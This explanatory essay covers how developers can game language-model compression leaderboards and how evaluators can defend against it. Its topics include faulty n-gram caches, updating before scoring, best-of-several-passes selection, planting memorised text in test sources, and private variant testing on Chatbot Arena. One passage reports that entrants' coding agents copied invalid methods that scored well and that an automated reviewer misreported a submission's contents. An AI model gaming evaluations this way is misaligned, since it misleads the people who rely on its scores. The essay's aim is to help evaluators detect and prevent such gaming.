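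Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, dates the ban on n-gram caches to 27 March and complains that it was retroactive. His own entry, which scored 0.9642, stopped counting that day. Paudel and Sheshappanavar filtered out entries below 0.9 as suspicious, so a score like his would have passed, and other faulty caches may have passed too. They found that n-gram methods were the clearest source of improvement among the 429 entries below 1.10, with an average gain of 0.080. At least 368 of those 429 scores were unverified, and some of the gain may come from the same arithmetical error.

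A cache can legitimately lower the loss if it stores only earlier text and its probabilities add up to one, though part of the gain comes from repeated menus and cookie notices. An ensemble can also do so if it averages its models' probabilities with weights chosen before the next token is known.

The same fault can arise without a hash table when someone combines a model that predicts tokens with one that predicts bytes. Suppose the only tokens are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", each with a probability of 25%. Splitting each token's loss evenly between its two bytes gives the first byte of each token a probability of 50%. Two tokens start with "a" and two with "b", so each letter gets 100%, and the probabilities for the first byte add up to 200%.

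Overcounting bytes also lowers the score. If a text has 3.7 bytes per token and the program counts 3.8, a score of 1.10 bits per byte falls to 1.07. The contest's FAQ lists such errors as grounds for disqualification and requires entrants who change the tokenizer to prove that their score is correct.

### Learning from a token before scoring it

Updating a model during the test, called test-time training, is fair if the model makes its final prediction for each token before training on that token. The model is then a sequential learner, like Laplace's rule, and the luck bound still applies.

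The eight coin tosses from the theory show what happens when the update comes before the score. Laplace's rule needs 7.98 bits when it predicts each toss and then adds it to its counts. If it adds the toss first, the eight probabilities multiply to 1/60 and the total is 5.91 bits, which is lower than the 6.49 bits for the best coin chosen in hindsight. The probabilities are again too large. On the first toss, the rule would have given 2/3 to heads if heads came up and 2/3 to tails if tails came up, which adds up to 4/3 instead of 1.

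OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights an entry that scored each chunk of a document before training a small set of added weights on it and moving to the next. The entry reset those weights at the end of each document. OpenAI calls this and a few similar methods valid under the rules, but notes that they needed careful review.

The organisers rejected two entries whose authors also described them as score-first. *Record* (aamodbhatt, 2026) claimed 0.1181 bits per byte with a program that went through the text twice. Its cache held little early in the first pass, so the program scored the early chunks again once the cache was full, when it already contained those chunks. Valerio-oai closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had already learned in the first.

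Sarimsaljook (2026), in *Record*, made three passes with different training histories and kept the lowest loss that any pass achieved on each token. The claimed score was 1.0523, compared with the official record of 1.1233. Sarimsaljook argued that each pass scored every token before training on it, and that sliding windows also process each token several times. Another participant, andrew-medrano, replied that a sliding window uses a fixed rule to decide which score counts, while this program chose after seeing which score was best. Valerio-oai agreed that the entry was invalid and called the method "the same as training on the eval set".

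The two-symbol text shows why andrew-medrano was right. Suppose one pass gives A 90% and B 10%, and another gives A 10% and B 90%. Each pass is a proper prediction, but choosing the better one after seeing the symbol gives a score of 90% whichever symbol comes, like the faulty program in the table. Choosing among three passes separately for each token can gain up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on every token, while choosing one pass for the whole text gains at most 1.58 bits in total over a fixed mixture of the three.

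It is not entirely clear whether test-time training entries followed these rulings. Paudel and Sheshappanavar say some common variants adapt to the whole test text before scoring it, which the organisers' rulings would forbid. Their description may be imprecise, since OpenAI reproduced every entry on the official record list.

Even when updating is fair, a leaderboard should not rank updating models alongside frozen ones, because the two kinds of score measure different things.

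### Planting text where the evaluator will collect it

A developer can also try to influence the test text. The simplest way is to publish the model's own output on sites that the evaluator uses. This makes the test text more like the model's writing, which the model predicts especially well. Both conditions of the guarantees still hold, because the model has not seen the published pages.

Planting text is a more powerful way to game the score. The developer writes ordinary articles or programs, trains the model on them many times without publishing them, and then releases them during the evaluation window. The model has memorised these pages, but they look new and no search of older text will find them.

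Suppose a developer's model compresses each planted document to 0.5% of its original size, while rival models compress it to 6%. The developer would have to plant about 305 of the 7,000 test documents to gain 0.24 points overall, which was Gemma-4-31B's lead in July. That would be difficult on GitHub, because the pool of new projects is enormous, and close to impossible on BBC News, because only the BBC publishes there. But planting 25 documents would be enough to gain 0.02 points, the gap between second and third place.

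An evaluator who lists the documents on which one model leads by far more than usual will find planted ones quickly. On a document of 10,000 bytes, a lead of 0.24 points is 192 bits, while the planted document gives a lead of 4,400 bits. A cautious developer could make planted documents harder to spot by training on each one fewer times and planting more of them, but the attack would then require more resources.

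### Entering many variants

On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

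Cohere employees helped write the paper. The company enters its own models and was unhappy with how rarely visitors saw them. It also entered private variants for the study, to measure how much a company gains from picking its best result.

Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' prompts to train on. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Publishing every Arena score would not remove that gain, because it came from training for the test.

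Under log loss, picking the best of 27 variants lowers the total loss on a long text by at most log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, compared with a mixture of all 27 fixed before the test. The single planted document in the example above lowers it by over 900 times as much. But the bound doesn't limit the best variant's lead over a typical one, so if the variants differ by chance on this month's text, the lucky one will look better than it is.

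The June and July collections give a rough estimate of how far the best of several variants would lead by chance. The scores of ten large models shifted relative to each other with a standard deviation of 0.020 points between the two collections, which implies noise of about 0.014 points in each. The best of 27 equally good models would therefore beat their average by about two standard deviations, or 0.03 points. Variants of one model resemble each other more than unrelated models do, so their best would probably lead by less. A lead of this size is too small to overturn Gemma's but large enough to reorder the models just below it.

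Repeated testing on the same text is more dangerous, because developers can use each result to design the next variant. Parameter Golf's entrants could tune everything to one public text. For instance, the training set *paramgolf-mix-8b* was built to test whether adding code and mathematics to web pages changes the score on the official validation text.

The contest's FAQ bans picking the best of thousands of random starting points without disclosing it. A new record also had to improve on the old one by 0.005 nats per token, with enough repeated runs to reach p < 0.01. These rules guard against a lucky training run, but they don't stop two thousand entries from gradually adapting to the same pages.

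Another contest handles this better by having each team choose at most two of its entries, which the organisers retest on newly generated problems, according to an organiser's answer in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. A new-text leaderboard can likewise retest chosen entries on another month of text. Singh and colleagues also recommend that a leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

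### Defences in order of use

Before the evaluation window opens, each developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the model's weights and any accompanying code on a service that independently records the date. If the files the evaluator later runs have the same hash, they haven't changed since then, so they can't contain anything first written during the window. A public upload with a reliable date works equally well, but a date in a file name isn't enough because the developer chooses the name.

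The evaluator reveals the sources only after submissions close. Once a leaderboard has run for years, the evaluator can't keep its usual sites secret, but can publish a list of several hundred candidates and draw each month's sources by lot. Training for the whole list is close to training for ordinary text. The draw also means that anyone planting documents needs more of them to get the same effect, since most will be on sites that the evaluator doesn't use.

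During the test, the evaluator's program should hold the text. It gets the model's probability for every possible next token, records these probabilities, and only then reveals the true token. If the rules allow it, the model may then update itself. This enforces the score-then-update rule, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on an entrant's description of the method.

The program should also add up the probabilities at every position. If an entrant's code returns only a final loss, the evaluator can use a substitution test instead. They take a short text, try every token in the vocabulary at one position, run the complete scoring program each time, and add up the probabilities it assigns to those tokens. A sum above one exposes a faulty cache, an update in the wrong order or a choice among several passes. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, each position takes 1,024 runs, so the evaluator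 can check only a small sample of positions.

Reading the code is less dependable. An automated reviewer in the Parameter Golf community examined AnirudhRahul's corrected program, which existed only to test an n-gram cache, and reported a "pure-neural submission" with no such cache. OpenAI needed a bot to help with review because hundreds of entries arrived on some days and entrants' coding agents sometimes copied invalid methods that had scored well, but it used the bot only to flag entries for humans to check. On 26 March, one participant's project notes, which linked to a session with Anthropic's Claude, listed aamodbhatt's two-pass method as likely legal and put n-gram work ahead of improving the network.

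As a last check, the evaluator pays people to write new, unpublished articles, stories and programs, monitors them for AI use, and runs the leading models on the text without sending it to any company. Nobody can have planted this text, and it has no website template for a model to learn. If a model's lead shrinks sharply on it, the evaluator should suspect the public score. But commissioned text is expensive and may differ from what people publish on the web, so it works better for auditing a few leading models than for ranking eighty.

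Existing unpublished material is cheaper but less secure. LLMEval, a group that tests language models, takes questions for its LLMEval-Fair benchmark from unpublished university homework and exam papers, but some students may have posted the same questions online.

### What these defences don't stop

A hash gives little protection when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because outsiders can't check which weights are being used. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on Chatbot Arena was the version customers could buy.

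A developer can still plant small amounts of text on any site where anyone can publish. An evaluator can limit how many documents it takes from each account or project, but the developer can open more accounts. The practical answer is to treat leads of a few hundredths of a point as ties, since larger gains require planting enough text to be noticeable.

Training a model on text like the test sources is the hardest form of gaming to prevent, because it breaks no rule and often has a good purpose. Hiding the sources makes it less rewarding, and reporting a separate score for each source makes it easier to detect. Even with both measures, an evaluator can't tell whether a developer added more code to the training data to make the model better at programming or to raise its leaderboard rank, and the effect on the score is the same.
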